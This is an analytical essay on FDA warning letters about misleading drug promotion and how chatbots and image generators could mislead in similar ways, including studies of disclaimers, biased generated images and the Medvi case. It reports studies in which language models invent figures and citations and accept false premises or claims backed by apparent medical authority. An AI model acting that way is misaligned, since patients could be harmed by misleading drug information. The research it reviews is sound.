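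The FDA now seldom sends companies letters for openly promoting unapproved uses. Arnall Golden Gregory's *(In)Box Full of Letters* describes a recent exception, in which the FDA alleged that a company's emails to doctors implied its digestive drug could treat other conditions with overlapping symptoms. Companies have a strong reason to be careful because some have been prosecuted over unapproved uses. That threat doesn't deter a model, so models may make this error more often than marketers do today.

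Lopez-Martinez did not test for the faults cited in the Adcetris and Alymsys letters. His program ignored age, sex, dose and contraindications, and it would have passed an answer that left out the companion drugs. Peters and Chin-Yee counted summaries that left out which people were studied, but they compared the summaries with research abstracts, and a drug's indication is often narrower than the group in its trial. Whether models drop the qualifiers in a label's indication remains largely untested.

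### Links, disclaimers and "talk to your doctor"

Companies often put the missing information one click away, and the FDA has repeatedly objected. Law360's *Key Takeaways From FDA's Latest Social Media Warnings* describes a post for Xeomin, a botulinum toxin injection, with safety text that scrolled past quickly at the end of a video and more behind a link in the caption. The website for the opioid-withdrawal drug Lucemyra put side effects in a section that readers had to click to expand, and Covington reports that the FDA thought this made them less prominent than the benefits. In a 2026 advertisement for Ozempic, the risks came after music and a logo that seemed to signal the end. RAPS's *FDA cites Novo Nordisk again* reports that the FDA acknowledged an instruction to viewers at the top of the video but still objected.

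*Gimme Shelter*, from the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, advises companies that the FDA has not endorsed web addresses or QR codes as substitutes for risk information. The reasoning follows from the duty to reveal material facts. A reader who has seen only benefits has little reason to click, and the people who most need a warning may not know that it applies to them. Even a television commercial must state the major risks itself.

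Like a link, "talk to your doctor" doesn't tell the patient what the risks are. If a chatbot tells her that Examplin eases arthritis and adds only that she should ask her doctor whether it is right for her, she still doesn't know about the infections or that people with liver disease shouldn't take it. The FDA would not accept this from Examplin's maker, even though the drug requires a prescription. The answer is even less useful to someone who already has the tablets at home and wants to know tonight whether she can take them with a cold remedy.

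A chatbot has an advantage over an advertisement because the patient can ask a follow-up question, but she has to know there is something to ask. "Tell your doctor if you have ever had liver disease" is much more useful than "Talk to your doctor" because it includes the risk as well as the referral. A study that only counted mentions of doctors would miss this difference.

In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 medical questions to 17 language models released between 2022 and early 2025, three times each, and searched the answers for medical disclaimers. The questions came from common internet searches and covered five subjects equally, one of which was medication safety and drug interactions. Disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model, 12.4% from the 2023 models, 7.5% for 2024 and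 0.97% for 2025.

The researchers defined a disclaimer as a statement that the model was not a qualified medical professional, such as "I am an AI". They deliberately excluded advice to see a doctor, so the figures do not show that models stopped giving it. The 2022 baseline is also weak because it includes only one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. The decline was far from uniform, since Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash still gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers in 2024.

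Answers about medicines rarely included disclaimers to begin with, so there was little room for a decline. GPT-3.5 Turbo included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on medication safety. None of the four 2025 models included one on medication safety. The researchers suggest that developers may focus their policies on emotionally sensitive subjects and underestimate the risks of errors about drugs.

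A disclaimer such as "I am an AI" gives a patient no information about a drug. It may make her more careful, which is a good reason to include it, but it cannot make up for a missing contraindication. The FDA likewise found the general caution in the Austedo XR commercial inadequate. A model's risk information could improve even if it dropped every disclaimer, and a model that kept them all could still leave out the boxed warning.

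### Wegovy in 100 words

Some omissions are unavoidable when a writer has little space. In a September 2025 letter to Novo Nordisk, the FDA summarised Wegovy's label. The approved uses and their limits took up nearly 100 words, and the most serious and most common risks took up about 150 more. The risk summary included a boxed warning, three contraindications, warnings about eight kinds of harm and 16 common side effects. A 100-word summary has to cut more than half of this already condensed version.

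Here is an invented summary of exactly 100 words, in the style of a chatbot's answer:

> Wegovy is an injection that helps people lose weight and keep it off. It copies a natural hormone that controls appetite, and it also lowers the risk of heart attack and stroke. Side effects are mostly mild to moderate and include nausea, diarrhoea, vomiting and constipation, which usually ease as the body adjusts. Rare but serious risks include inflammation of the pancreas, gallbladder problems and thyroid tumours. Wegovy is not suitable for people with certain medical conditions, so you should discuss your history with your doctor before starting treatment. The full prescribing information has more safety details.

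If Novo Nordisk published this, the FDA could object to nearly every sentence. Most readers would probably still find it balanced, because it has more words on risks than on benefits.

| Wording | What the label adds | Similar objection |
|---|---|---|
| "helps people lose weight" | For people with obesity from age 12, or overweight adults with a related condition, alongside diet and activity | Adcetris, Alymsys |
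| "lowers the risk of heart attack and stroke" | Only for adults with cardiovascular disease who also have obesity or overweight | Adcetris |
| "mostly mild to moderate", "usually ease" | Stomach and bowel reactions made 4.3% of adults stop for good | Winfrey special |
| "Rare but serious", with thyroid tumours last | The thyroid risk has a boxed warning | Winfrey special, emails to doctors |
| "certain medical conditions" | Medullary thyroid cancer in the patient or family, MEN 2, or a serious allergic reaction to the drug | Adcetris, Winfrey special |
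| "read the full prescribing information" | Kidney injury, low blood sugar, suicidal thoughts and other warnings | Xeomin, Lucemyra |

The order of the risks matters because the FDA objected, in the letter about emails to doctors, to a list that was not in order of severity. Arnall Golden Gregory reports that the FDA has also faulted companies for telling patients that side effects are normal or likely to go away. The summary omits the label's limitation of use, which advises against combining Wegovy with other GLP-1 drugs.

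Lack of space does not explain these faults. The summary spends 65 of its 100 words on benefits, the hormone and general advice. Another invented summary of the same length uses them differently:

> Wegovy is used with diet and exercise to treat obesity in people aged 12 and over, and overweight in adults with a weight-related condition. It has a boxed warning about thyroid tumours. People should never take it if they or a relative has ever had medullary thyroid cancer, or if they have MEN 2 or have reacted severely to semaglutide. Combining it with other GLP-1 drugs is not recommended. Its other warnings cover pancreatitis (sometimes fatal), gallbladder disease, kidney injury, severe allergic reactions, low blood sugar, worsening diabetic eye disease, faster heartbeat and suicidal thoughts. Common side effects include nausea, diarrhoea, vomiting, constipation, stomach pain, headache, tiredness,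 indigestion and dizziness.

This version mentions the boxed warning, every contraindication and all eight kinds of harm. It leaves out the heart benefit, seven of the common side effects and all the numbers. The FDA probably wouldn't object to the missing benefit, but it might object to the list of warnings. Arnall Golden Gregory reports that in some of the 2026 letters, the FDA found risk information inadequate because it consisted only of headings or partial summaries. "Gallbladder disease" is little more than a heading, since it leaves out that some people needed surgery.

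The second summary is also harder to read. It doesn't explain MEN 2 or semaglutide, the drug's active ingredient, and it puts eight warnings into one sentence. The FDA's 2015 draft guidance criticised exhaustive lists for the same reason. A patient with no thyroid cancer in her family might well learn more from a summary that left out a few warnings and explained how to recognise pancreatitis.

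## Do generated images and video mislead in the ways the letters describe?

A photograph of a smiling patient beside a drug's name makes a claim without words. Viewers are likely to assume that the drug is part of the reason for the smile, and that other patients can expect to feel the same way. A writer can qualify a sentence about Examplin with "in 45% of patients" or "compared with 25% on a placebo", but a photograph can't easily show either figure. A company can print the figures over the picture, but the FDA has repeatedly decided that this does not correct the impression the picture gives.

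### Recovery from a disease that the drug only slows

Some drugs help patients by slowing their decline, which is especially hard to show in a picture. Suppose a man with heart disease can walk 350 metres in six minutes when he joins a trial. Thirty months later he can walk 320 metres on the drug, and without it he would have managed 280. An accurate film would show him walking less well than before, but it couldn't show that he would have walked 40 metres less without the drug.

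Attruby treats the same protein-deposit heart disease as Amvuttra. In its commercial, the actor Morgan Freeman tells viewers to "get busy livin'", while an older man attends his retirement party and visits a national park with his family. In the drug's trial, walking distance and health questionnaire scores worsened over 30 months in both groups, though more slowly on Attruby. In September 2025 the FDA objected that the commercial suggested patients could be carefree about the disease or live as they had before the diagnosis.

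On-screen text in the commercial told viewers that people taking Attruby and people not taking it had both got worse on the questionnaire. The FDA acknowledged this text but did not accept it as a correction.

On the same day, the FDA raised almost the same objection to an Amvuttra commercial. In it, a doctor hands two patients a ticket each, and the tickets lead to a whale-watching trip, a football game, a concert and a gondola ride up a mountain. The FDA again compared these scenes with a trial in which patients on the drug declined more slowly than patients on a placebo. The agency has since closed the case.

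Levy and Wicks (2025), lawyers who advise drug companies, argue in *FDA's Crackdown on Rx Drug Promotion Ramps Up with Release of Letters* that the FDA is going too far, and that showing patients as more than their disease should not count as overstating efficacy. This is reasonable, because people with serious heart disease do go to parties and parks, and a commercial that showed them only in bed would be inaccurate too. The objection seems stronger against the Attruby letter than the Amvuttra one. The man in the Attruby commercial might just be living with his disease, but in the Amvuttra commercial the adventure follows after the doctor hands over the ticket, so the pictures present the treatment as the cause of the adventure.

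### Before and after

A promotional video for Turalio, a drug for a rare joint tumour, features a real patient who loves gardening. In an animated flashback, vines drag her to the ground, the garden dies and the music turns tense. Then a dragonfly frees her and leads her back to a garden in bloom. The FDA objected that the video suggested every patient would be rid of the disease, and it treated the changes in "mood, lighting, and music" as part of the claim.

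After 25 weeks of the trial, tumours had responded in 38% of the 61 patients on Turalio, but had disappeared in only 15%. The response rate later reached 61%. The FDA also rejected the suggestion that the drug improves daily life. The trial measured stiffness and physical function, but 43% of the data for each were missing, so the results could not be interpreted.

The FDA accepted that Siobhan's account might accurately describe her own experience, but this did not make it typical. The video carried a disclaimer that outcomes vary, which the FDA again found inadequate. The company removed the video, according to Fierce Pharma's *Daiichi Sankyo receives FDA untitled letter*, and the FDA later closed the case.

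Like single-arm trials, before-and-after pictures have no control group. They also introduce selection bias, because the company chooses which patient to show.

### Competing with the risks

Pictures can also weaken a commercial's major statement by distracting the viewer. In the Nexlizet commercial, cartoon "lipid lurkers" swam through an artery, did flips and talked to one another while the narrator read the risks, according to Covington. The FDA objected to loud music, frequent scene changes, quick camera movements and close-ups in a commercial for FluMist, a nasal spray flu vaccine. It also found the on-screen text too small and badly placed.

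Pictures can also contradict the narration. King & Spalding's chart of the 2025 letters lists an objection that a commercial for the leukaemia drug Calquence played down the drug's serious side effects by showing an active lifestyle. A viewer could hear the whole warning and still conclude from the pictures that the side effects aren't very bad.

The industry's main complaint about these objections is that nobody knows what the FDA will accept. In *FDA Tightens the Reins on DTC Drug Ads* (2025), the consultancy ProPharma reviewed letters about 38 television commercials, about 25 of which objected to how the major statement was presented. Most of the commercials faulted for this had at least five scene changes during the major statement. But many of the commercials not faulted for this had four or five, and several also had noticeable camera movement. The FDA has not defined a "scene change".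 ProPharma advises companies to have no more than five, though some commercials with five were faulted and others were not.

ProPharma also noticed that many of the commercials that didn't draw this objection had slower scenes with less in them, so the FDA may be applying a consistent standard that a count of scenes doesn't capture. This is hard to check because the FDA has posted only storyboards and many of the videos are no longer online.

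DTC Perspectives' *The Tidal Wave of Violation Letters* (2025) adds that many of the commercials had been cleared before they aired, and calls the FDA's judgements subjective. If they were cleared, the same pictures were acceptable one year and misleading the next, so the letters are a poor guide to exactly how much movement is too much. The rule's test is whether sounds or images are likely to interfere with comprehension. Researchers could study that by showing people different versions of a commercial and asking what risks they remember.

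### The wrong user

The FluMist commercial also raised a problem about who can give themselves the vaccine, separate from any exaggerated benefits or obscured risks. The FDA has approved FluMist for people aged 2 to 49, but those under 18 should not give it to themselves. In one scene, young people drinking milkshakes in a diner discuss ordering it online, and a girl explains that it is "a vaccine you give yourself." The FDA thought the actors looked 17 or younger, and concluded that the scene suggested teenagers could buy and use the vaccine without an adult.

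Fierce Pharma's *AstraZeneca TV spot for at-home FluMist lands in FDA crosshairs* points out that the commercial never gives the actors' ages. In another scene, a child says her mother gives her the vaccine, while on-screen text says a caregiver should give it. The FDA found the text insufficient.

The actors' real ages would not determine whether an ad misleads, because viewers go by how old people look. A person in a generated image has no real age, so the company has to judge how old the face looks.

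### What image generators show by default

An image generator is a model, trained on captioned pictures, that produces a new picture from a written description, or prompt. The prompt leaves most of the picture unspecified, so the model fills in the rest from patterns in its training data. If it tends to show people as healthy and happy, a user could produce a misleading advertisement without asking for one.

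The most relevant test is *What does an AI-generated “cancer survivor” look like?* (Senft Everson, Gaysynsky and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the US National Cancer Institute. They generated 160 images with DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion in spring 2024. Half the prompts asked for a "cancer survivor" and half for a "cancer patient". Pairs of coders described each image without knowing which prompt or tool had produced it.

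| Feature of the image | "Cancer survivor" | "Cancer patient" |
|---|---|---|
| Looks healthy | 80% | 21% |
| Positive expression | 69% | 31% |
| Looks aged 18 to 39 | 51% | 19% |
| In a medical setting | 3% | 23% |
| In bed | 0% | 29% |

The institute counts people as survivors from the moment of diagnosis, so the two prompts can describe the same person, but the models drew quite different people for them. An advertiser who used the "patient" image to show life before a drug and the "survivor" image to show life after it would have something close to the Turalio video, even though neither prompt mentioned a drug or a recovery.

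Unlike the people in the commercials, the survivors in the generated images usually stood or sat against a plain background and rarely did anything. None of the images resembled the Amvuttra whale-watching trip. The study also didn't ask for pictures of treatment, and both tools are now old. It shows that one word can make a generated person look well, but not that current models exaggerate what drugs do.

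Some generated images of illness and disability are gloomy rather than cheerful. *Investigating Disability Representations in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) describes earlier work in which disabled people assessed generated images of disability and found that the models often showed people as sad, lonely or in wheelchairs. The models may therefore exaggerate in both directions, making people with a condition look too miserable and people who have recovered look too well. In a before-and-after advertisement, both errors would make the drug look better.

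Image generators also often misrepresent who gets a disease. Wiegand, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients*, generated 9,060 images of people with 29 diseases using tools from Adobe, Microsoft, Meta and Midjourney. They compared the patients' apparent age, sex and ethnicity with real data on who gets each disease. All three were accurate in only two cases, both from Meta's tool. Of 14 diseases that mainly affect a particular group, Midjourney depicted the right group for nine and Adobe for two. Adobe's and Meta's tools both depicted women with prostate cancer.

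Wiegand's team suspects that the training data contain few pictures of real patients, and that attempts to make the models less biased may have led them to show women with diseases that affect only men. A company would presumably notice a woman in an advertisement for a prostate cancer drug, but it could more easily miss a person who looks a few years too young, which the FDA objected to in the FluMist commercial.

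Generated images could also mislead through body weight. Between 88% and 96% of the generated people looked normal in weight, compared with 63% of the general population. The researchers advise caution because the pictures didn't show whole bodies. But if the same tendency appeared in an advertisement for Wegovy, which is only for people with obesity or overweight, the picture would suggest that slim people should take it.

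However, many of the mismatches would not interest the FDA. A drug's indication seldom depends on ethnicity, so showing too many white patients can be unfair and inaccurate without suggesting an unapproved use.

Nobody appears to have tested how video generators depict recovery when the prompt doesn't specify it. The closest study is *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, in which four pharmacists scored health images and videos from tools including OpenAI's Sora 2 and Google's Veo 3.1. Its 20 prompts covered common medical conditions and unsafe requests, and its main analysis combined images with videos.

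The predictions for video are therefore inferences. If models have learned from films and commercials, they will probably mark recovery with brighter light and happier music, as the makers of the Turalio video did. A model asked for a lively commercial will probably keep it lively while the narrator reads the risks, unless the prompt asks for calm. Researchers could test the first prediction by generating many clips of "a patient six months after starting treatment" for a drug that only slows decline, then asking people who haven't seen the prompts how healthy the patients look.

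### Whether viewers can tell

The reasoning in the letters depends on viewers believing what a picture suggests. People might discount generated pictures if they could easily recognise them, but the evidence suggests they often can't.

In *Perception of AI-generated smile versus real orthodontic treatment outcomes* (Tirkkonen, Gasparello and colleagues, 2026), 288 people in Brazil rated the attractiveness of real and AI-generated smiles for three patients whose teeth had been straightened. The researchers made the generated smiles by uploading each patient's pre-treatment photograph to ChatGPT and asking for a "realistic perfect smile". The generated smiles scored 78.8 out of 100, and the real results scored 37.9. Dentists recognised only 39% of the generated smiles as AI-made, and laypeople 41%.

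By this measure, a clinic that advertised with the generated smiles would be promising roughly twice the result it had delivered. The prompt specified perfection, though, so the study doesn't show what a model produces by default. It also included only three patients and measured attractiveness rather than dental health.

The same researchers repeated the comparison with whole faces in *Comparing Facial Attractiveness and Professional Acceptance* (Gasparello, Tirkkonen and colleagues, 2026) and found a smaller gap, 68.8 against 54.4. Recognition was even poorer, with laypeople spotting 34% of the generated faces and dentists 35%. The two surveys ran on the same dates with the same numbers of dentists, students and laypeople, so they probably used the same participants and are not independent evidence. In both, the researchers asked directly whether each picture was AI-generated, and someone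 scrolling through social media would probably be less suspicious.

Specialists can miss generated medical images too. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) reports an experiment by Tordjman and colleagues in which 17 radiologists examined real and synthetic X-rays. Before they knew the purpose of the study, 41% noticed that the images from ChatGPT were AI-generated. Even after the researchers told them that some images were synthetic, they misclassified 25%, compared with about 50% expected from guessing.

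Recognising a generated picture may not change what people think of it. In *Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Strabismus Surgery Video-Based Education*, patients generally had difficulty telling that a video about eye surgery was AI-generated, and did not feel that the use of AI made it less educational. The researchers had supervised and edited that video, so the patients' trust was probably reasonable, but the same trust would be misplaced in a video that nobody had checked.

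### Weight-loss advertisements on Meta's platforms

Advertisers already use generated before-and-after pictures to sell drugs. In December 2025, 35 attorneys general, mostly from US states, asked Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to act against misleading advertisements for weight-loss drugs. Their letter, *Weight Loss Advertisements* (2025), describes an advertisement for the seller TrimRx in which an AI-generated woman loses 208 pounds while a voice exclaims "Three weeks you guys". Taken literally, that is almost ten pounds a day. Other advertisements featured nurses, pharmacists and a police officer who do not exist.

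Some of the pictures were less crude. An advertisement for Direct Meds claimed a loss of 58 pounds, and the attorneys general found it difficult to tell that its "before" clip was AI-generated without replaying it and studying the details. Many advertisements promised rapid weight loss without adequate information about risks, and one for the seller Medvi guaranteed "no side effects". Most of the sellers offered compounded drugs, which pharmacies mix themselves and the FDA has not approved.

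These advertisements contain several of the faults the FDA's letters describe, including before-and-after scenes that overstate the benefit and appeals to the wrong users. The state attorneys general complained that some encouraged young women who might not qualify for treatment to lose weight before a holiday. But they did not count how many of the advertisements used AI, and they chose the examples to persuade Meta to act. The advertisers presumably wanted dramatic pictures, so the examples are evidence of how people use generators rather than of what generators produce by default.

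Meta's rules already prohibit side-by-side comparisons and close-ups of bodies in weight-loss advertising. Meta also gives advertisers a tool for disclosing AI-generated content, but many of the advertisements carried no disclosure. The attorneys general asked Meta to label generated content more prominently, to find and remove unlabelled material, and to ban AI-generated spokespeople, testimonials and before-and-after images from weight-loss drug advertising.

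A ban would deal with the problem more directly than a label. From an "AI-generated" label, viewers would learn that the woman isn't real, but not how much weight patients usually lose or what the side effects are. The FDA found "outcomes may vary" inadequate in the Turalio video, and a note about how the company made the pictures would correct the impression even less. But a ban would also cover accurate generated pictures, and it wouldn't cover real but unrepresentative photographs. The FDA considered Siobhan's video misleading even though she is a real patient.

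### Why checking the words is not enough

The usual way to check AI-written health claims is to compare each sentence with a source, as Williams's program did with trial records. That method would miss most of the faults in these commercials. The on-screen text about decline in the Attruby commercial agrees with the label. "A vaccine you give yourself" is true of FluMist when an adult is speaking, but the script doesn't show that the speaker looks 17. Even if the risk statement in the Nexlizet commercial matched the label word for word, the cartoons would still distract viewers from it.

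A better check would begin by describing the pictures in words. A reviewer could then compare a claim such as "A man with this heart disease walks through a national park without tiring" with the walking distances in the trial. This should work fairly well for people's apparent age and activities, but less well for music, lighting and pace, which are hard to put into words and which the FDA judges by their combined effect.

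Checking the prompt would not replace checking the picture. The prompt "A photograph of a cancer survivor" doesn't specify the person's health, but four out of five of the pictures it produced showed someone who looked healthy.

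## Which AI errors do the letters not foresee?

The 99% survival figure on Anktiva's website came from a real trial, and the FDA never suggested otherwise. Most of the promotion in the letters is similar, with a company presenting true data too favourably in a finished advertisement. A chatbot can mislead without any data, by inventing a figure or agreeing with a patient's mistake, and only that patient may ever see the answer.

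### Invented facts and references

Drug companies have little reason to make up a trial, because a reviewer would soon notice that it didn't exist. A language model can produce a plausible sentence whether or not it has learned the fact, so if a patient asks what percentage of people stopped taking Examplin because of side effects, it might make up an answer like "about 6%".

A model can invent the evidence for a claim as well as the claim. When the FDA objects to a reference, it usually says that a real study doesn't support the company's claim. An invented study is easier to catch than a misused one. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) asked five models about orthodontics and checked the citations in the answers against PubMed and CrossRef, two databases of published research, for *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*. A drug company would normally check its citations this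 way before releasing a brochure, but few patients would check the citations in a model's answer.

Allaf and Ozcan also object to counting every invention equally, since a clinician who acts on an invented treatment protocol could do far more harm than one who trusts an invented citation. In drug information, an invented dose could put someone in hospital, while an invented reference for a correct dose is a nuisance. But invented references can make other errors more convincing. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* uses the term "clinical language shielding" for false claims presented with medical vocabulary and made-up references, which readers trust because of how they sound.

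### Mistakes in the question

A chatbot can accept a mistaken belief in a user's question, an error that doesn't arise in a brochure because the company decides what it says. For example, "How soon after starting Examplin can I drop the methotrexate?" assumes that the patient can stop taking methotrexate, although the label says she should keep taking it. "Usually after three months" would be a natural reply, but a harmful one.

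Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025), at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, tested an extreme version of this problem in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*. They wrote 300 patient cases that each contained one invented test, sign or disease, and had physicians validate them. The inventions included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign", according to HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*. Six models responded to every case under three conditions, which produced 5,400 answers. The researchers counted an answer as a failure if the model elaborated on the invented detail.

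The models failed in 66% of cases on average. Adding a caution to the prompt reduced this to 44%. The caution was a single line reminding the model that the information might be inaccurate, according to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*. GPT-4o did best, with its failure rate falling from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero made no significant difference.

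Peters and Chin-Yee found almost the reverse for overgeneralisation. Lowering the temperature reduced it, and telling the models to avoid inaccuracies increased it. The two errors probably need different remedies. A model that checks the user's information may flag "serum neurostatin", but "the drug improves symptoms" doesn't look inaccurate, so a general warning doesn't show the model what to correct.

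The 66% is not an estimate of how often chatbots mislead patients, because patients seldom type the name of a test that doesn't exist. They are more likely to misremember a drug's name or repeat something a friend told them, and models may have learned corrections to the more common mistakes. The six models are also old now.

A second study from the same group, in *The Lancet Digital Health*, used more realistic material: real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation added, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by physicians. Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, reports more than a million prompts across nine leading models, while Dennstädt's *Medical False Statements* gives totals of more than 3.4 million prompts and 20 models. The false recommendation in one note told a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and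 several models accepted it.

With neutral prompts, the models accepted 46.1% of the false claims in the discharge notes but only 8.9% of those from Reddit. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, concluded that the way a claim is written affects whether these models accept it more than its correctness does. The gap is weak evidence for this, because the two sources seem to have contained different claims. The models may have learned from text debunking the common myths found on Reddit, whereas doctors made up the false advice in the notes for the study.

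Adding bad arguments to the false claims gave a better test of Klang's conclusion. Models were almost 20 percentage points less likely to accept a claim when told that many people supported it, but more likely to accept it when told that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed it. This suggests that models have learned to reject some kinds of persuasion but still accept claims that appear to have medical authority. Drug sellers' websites often have that authoritative tone, though the study didn't test sales pages.

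GPT-4o, a general model, accepted 10.6% of the false claims overall, while some models trained for medicine did much worse. MediPhi, another medical model, accepted none, but only because it refused to answer almost everything. A company choosing a model to write about drugs therefore can't assume that a medical model is safer than a general one.

### Answers that nobody files

OPDP can object to a commercial because every viewer sees the same one and the company has filed a copy. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, and the wording can change with the phrasing of the question, the earlier conversation or an update to the model. If claimed authority also affects answers in ordinary conversations, a patient who writes "my specialist told me" could get worse information than one who writes "I read online".

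A regulator who asked a chatbot a small number of questions could easily miss a rare error. Suppose the chatbot leaves out Examplin's liver contraindication in 1% of its answers. A reviewer who read 100 answers would have a 37% chance of seeing no omission, and would need to read about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If 200,000 people asked the question, about 2,000 would get an answer with the omission. One bad answer cited in a letter would also be weak evidence of how often the chatbot made the error. A useful test would be more like Lopez-Martinez's, with thousands of questions and a program to check the replies.

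In one respect, chatbots should be easier to police than the sales representatives whose conversations the GAO worried about, because a chat leaves a written transcript that the user can keep. But someone has to recognise that an answer is misleading before reporting it, and a patient who has never heard of a contraindication won't notice when an answer omits it. The FDA's Bad Ad programme depends heavily on reports from doctors and pharmacists, who mostly won't see their patients' chats.

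### Sellers of compounded weight-loss drugs

The letters that come closest to AI-written promotion went to telehealth companies that sell compounded versions of Wegovy, Zepbound and similar drugs. Federal law generally bars pharmacies from copying approved drugs, with exceptions that include shortages. The FDA declared an end to the shortage of tirzepatide (the active ingredient in Zepbound) in December 2024 and of semaglutide (the active ingredient in Wegovy) in February 2025. Many sellers then added ingredients such as vitamin B12 and argued that the result was no longer a copy. In April 2026, the FDA said that such a product may still count as a copy unless the prescriber documents that the change makes a significant difference for the particular patient.

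The FDA sent sellers of compounded GLP-1 drugs more than 40 warning letters in late 2025 (McDermott Will & Schulte, *FDA takes aim at misleading claims for compounded GLP-1 drugs*, 2026) and announced another 30 on 3 March 2026 (Venable, *FDA’s Latest GLP 1 Crackdown*, 2026). Another 25 appeared on 16 June. Some recipients of the June letters had described their products as clinically studied ingredients or said that they came from an "FDA-approved pharmacy" (Bloomberg Government, *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats*, 2026).

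The letters are close to a standard form. Those to Join Josie (FDA, 2026) and Kin Meds (FDA, 2026), both dated 20 February, open with paragraphs that are almost identical apart from the names and addresses. In both, the FDA says it reviewed the seller's website in December 2025. In a June letter to Ready Med (FDA, 2026), the FDA explained that the seller's name on a pictured label suggested that the seller had made the drug, and that the phrase "the same active ingredient in Ozempic® and Rybelsus®" suggested that the FDA had approved or evaluated the product. The FDA relied on a section of the law that applies the "in any particular" test to the promotion of compounded drugs.

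The FDA's objection to "same active ingredient" follows the familiar pattern, because it concerned what the words implied and didn't require showing that they were false. But the FDA can't check the promotion against the label as usual, because a compounded drug has no FDA-approved label. That may be one reason these letters concentrate on who made the drug and whether the FDA had evaluated it.

### Medvi

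Medvi received one of the 30 letters announced in March, according to a list by Moon, Alkire and Close. Matthew Gallagher built the company in Los Angeles with AI services including ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and the image and video generators Midjourney and Runway. *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi* (Buntz, 2026) gives the fullest account of it. Medvi does the marketing, while outside companies supply the doctors, pharmacies and shipping. It reported 250,000 customers by the end of 2025. On 2 April 2026 *The New York Times* profiled it as a business with two full-time employees, Gallagher and his brother, and projected sales of $1.8 billion for the year.

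In May 2025 the technology site Futurism reported that Medvi's website showed AI-generated patients, before-and-after photographs that had circulated online for years but now had different faces, and the logos of news organisations that had not covered the company. One doctor named on the website, Tzvi Doron, said he had nothing to do with Medvi and asked it to remove him. Mediaweek's *AI could make MEDVi $1b in sales* reports that Gallagher acknowledged the altered photographs to the *Times*, which called some of the advertisements "A.I. slop".

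The invented doctors got most of the attention after the profile appeared. On 3 April, Buntz found more than 5,000 active results for "medvi" in Meta's public ad library. Many ran under the names of physicians who apparently didn't exist, including "Professor Albust Dongledore" and "Dr. Robert Whitworth", whose Facebook page gave an address that Buntz couldn't match to a real place. Several of these doctors used identical scripts. Business Insider linked one "MD" profile to a phone number in Angola and found that it had earlier been associated with a gospel musician. It linked another to a clothing shop in the Republic of Congo. After Business Insider questioned Gallagher, the number of active ads fell to about 2,800.

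The FDA sent its letter on 20 February, six weeks before the profile. The table compares the problems journalists reported with those the FDA cited.

| Problem | Where it appeared | Cited by the FDA |
|---|---|---|
| Bottles and vials with Medvi's name, although pharmacies make the drugs | medvi.io and medvi.org | Yes, on medvi.io |
| "Same active ingredient as Wegovy® and Ozempic®" | medvi.io | Yes |
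| Invented doctors | Facebook advertisements | No |
| Before-and-after photographs with altered faces | Medvi's website | No |
| Logos implying news coverage | Medvi's website | No |
| A real doctor who denied any connection | Medvi's website | No |

The FDA warned that its list might not be complete, so it didn't clear anything it left out. It reviewed a website, not Facebook, and some of the pictures may have been gone by then. The two faults it cited have little to do with AI. A human designer could have drawn the same bottle, and the FDA objected to the name on it without mentioning how Medvi made the picture.

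The law is broad enough to cover the invented doctors, since a fictional physician who recommends a drug is plainly a misleading "particular". The existing letters also partly cover them. When the FDA held Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly responsible for what their paid consultants said in the Winfrey special, it compared real doctors' remarks with the drugs' labels. But no one doubted who was speaking, and a reviewer who checked only the remarks would miss an invented doctor whose statements were accurate.

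Gallagher defended AI doctors as no different from the stock photographs of doctors that advertisers have always used. He has a point about an anonymous model in a white coat, but the page for "Dr. Robert Whitworth" gives him a name, a title and an address, which invites readers to rely on his judgement. Medvi's website carried a note that people in its advertisements "may be actors or AI portraying doctors", but it was at the bottom of a site that someone scrolling through Facebook might never visit.

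Medvi's other defence was that medvi.io belonged to an affiliate, a marketer that earns money by sending customers to Medvi. Gallagher said this in an April statement, adding that his company had never received a letter from the FDA. Buntz found reasons to doubt this defence, as did Dupré (2026) in *AI-Powered Drug Marketer Medvi Responds After Allegations About Fake Doctors and Patients*. The FDA had addressed the letter to "MEDVi, LLC". When Futurism first examined medvi.io, the site had no notice about affiliates and gave Medvi's own email address for enquiries. The company didn't tell Dupré who the affiliate was or when it had taken over the site.

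When the FDA reviewed medvi.io, Medvi's main site, medvi.org, showed the same AI-generated bottles. They disappeared after the letter, but Dupré found a working page on medvi.org with AI-generated doctors in Medvi coats and a bottle of tirzepatide tablets. The label told patients to "take one table" twice a day. The FDA has approved tirzepatide as an injection, and a neurosurgeon told Dupré that the tablets had no more published evidence for weight loss than compounded cardboard. Generated pictures often contain spelling mistakes like the one on the label, which a proofreader would catch. The claim that the tablets are for weight loss is much more serious, and would be just as misleading if the label were spelled correctly.

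### Who answers for a chatbot's claim?

Gallagher told Business Insider that perhaps 30% of Medvi's advertising came through affiliates. A seller that put a chatbot on its website could similarly blame the company that built the model. That excuse shouldn't work, because the legal test is whether the promotion is misleading, not what software wrote it. Medvi's website also said it did not guarantee the accuracy of its AI-generated material. The FDA has rejected milder disclaimers that failed to correct a misleading impression.

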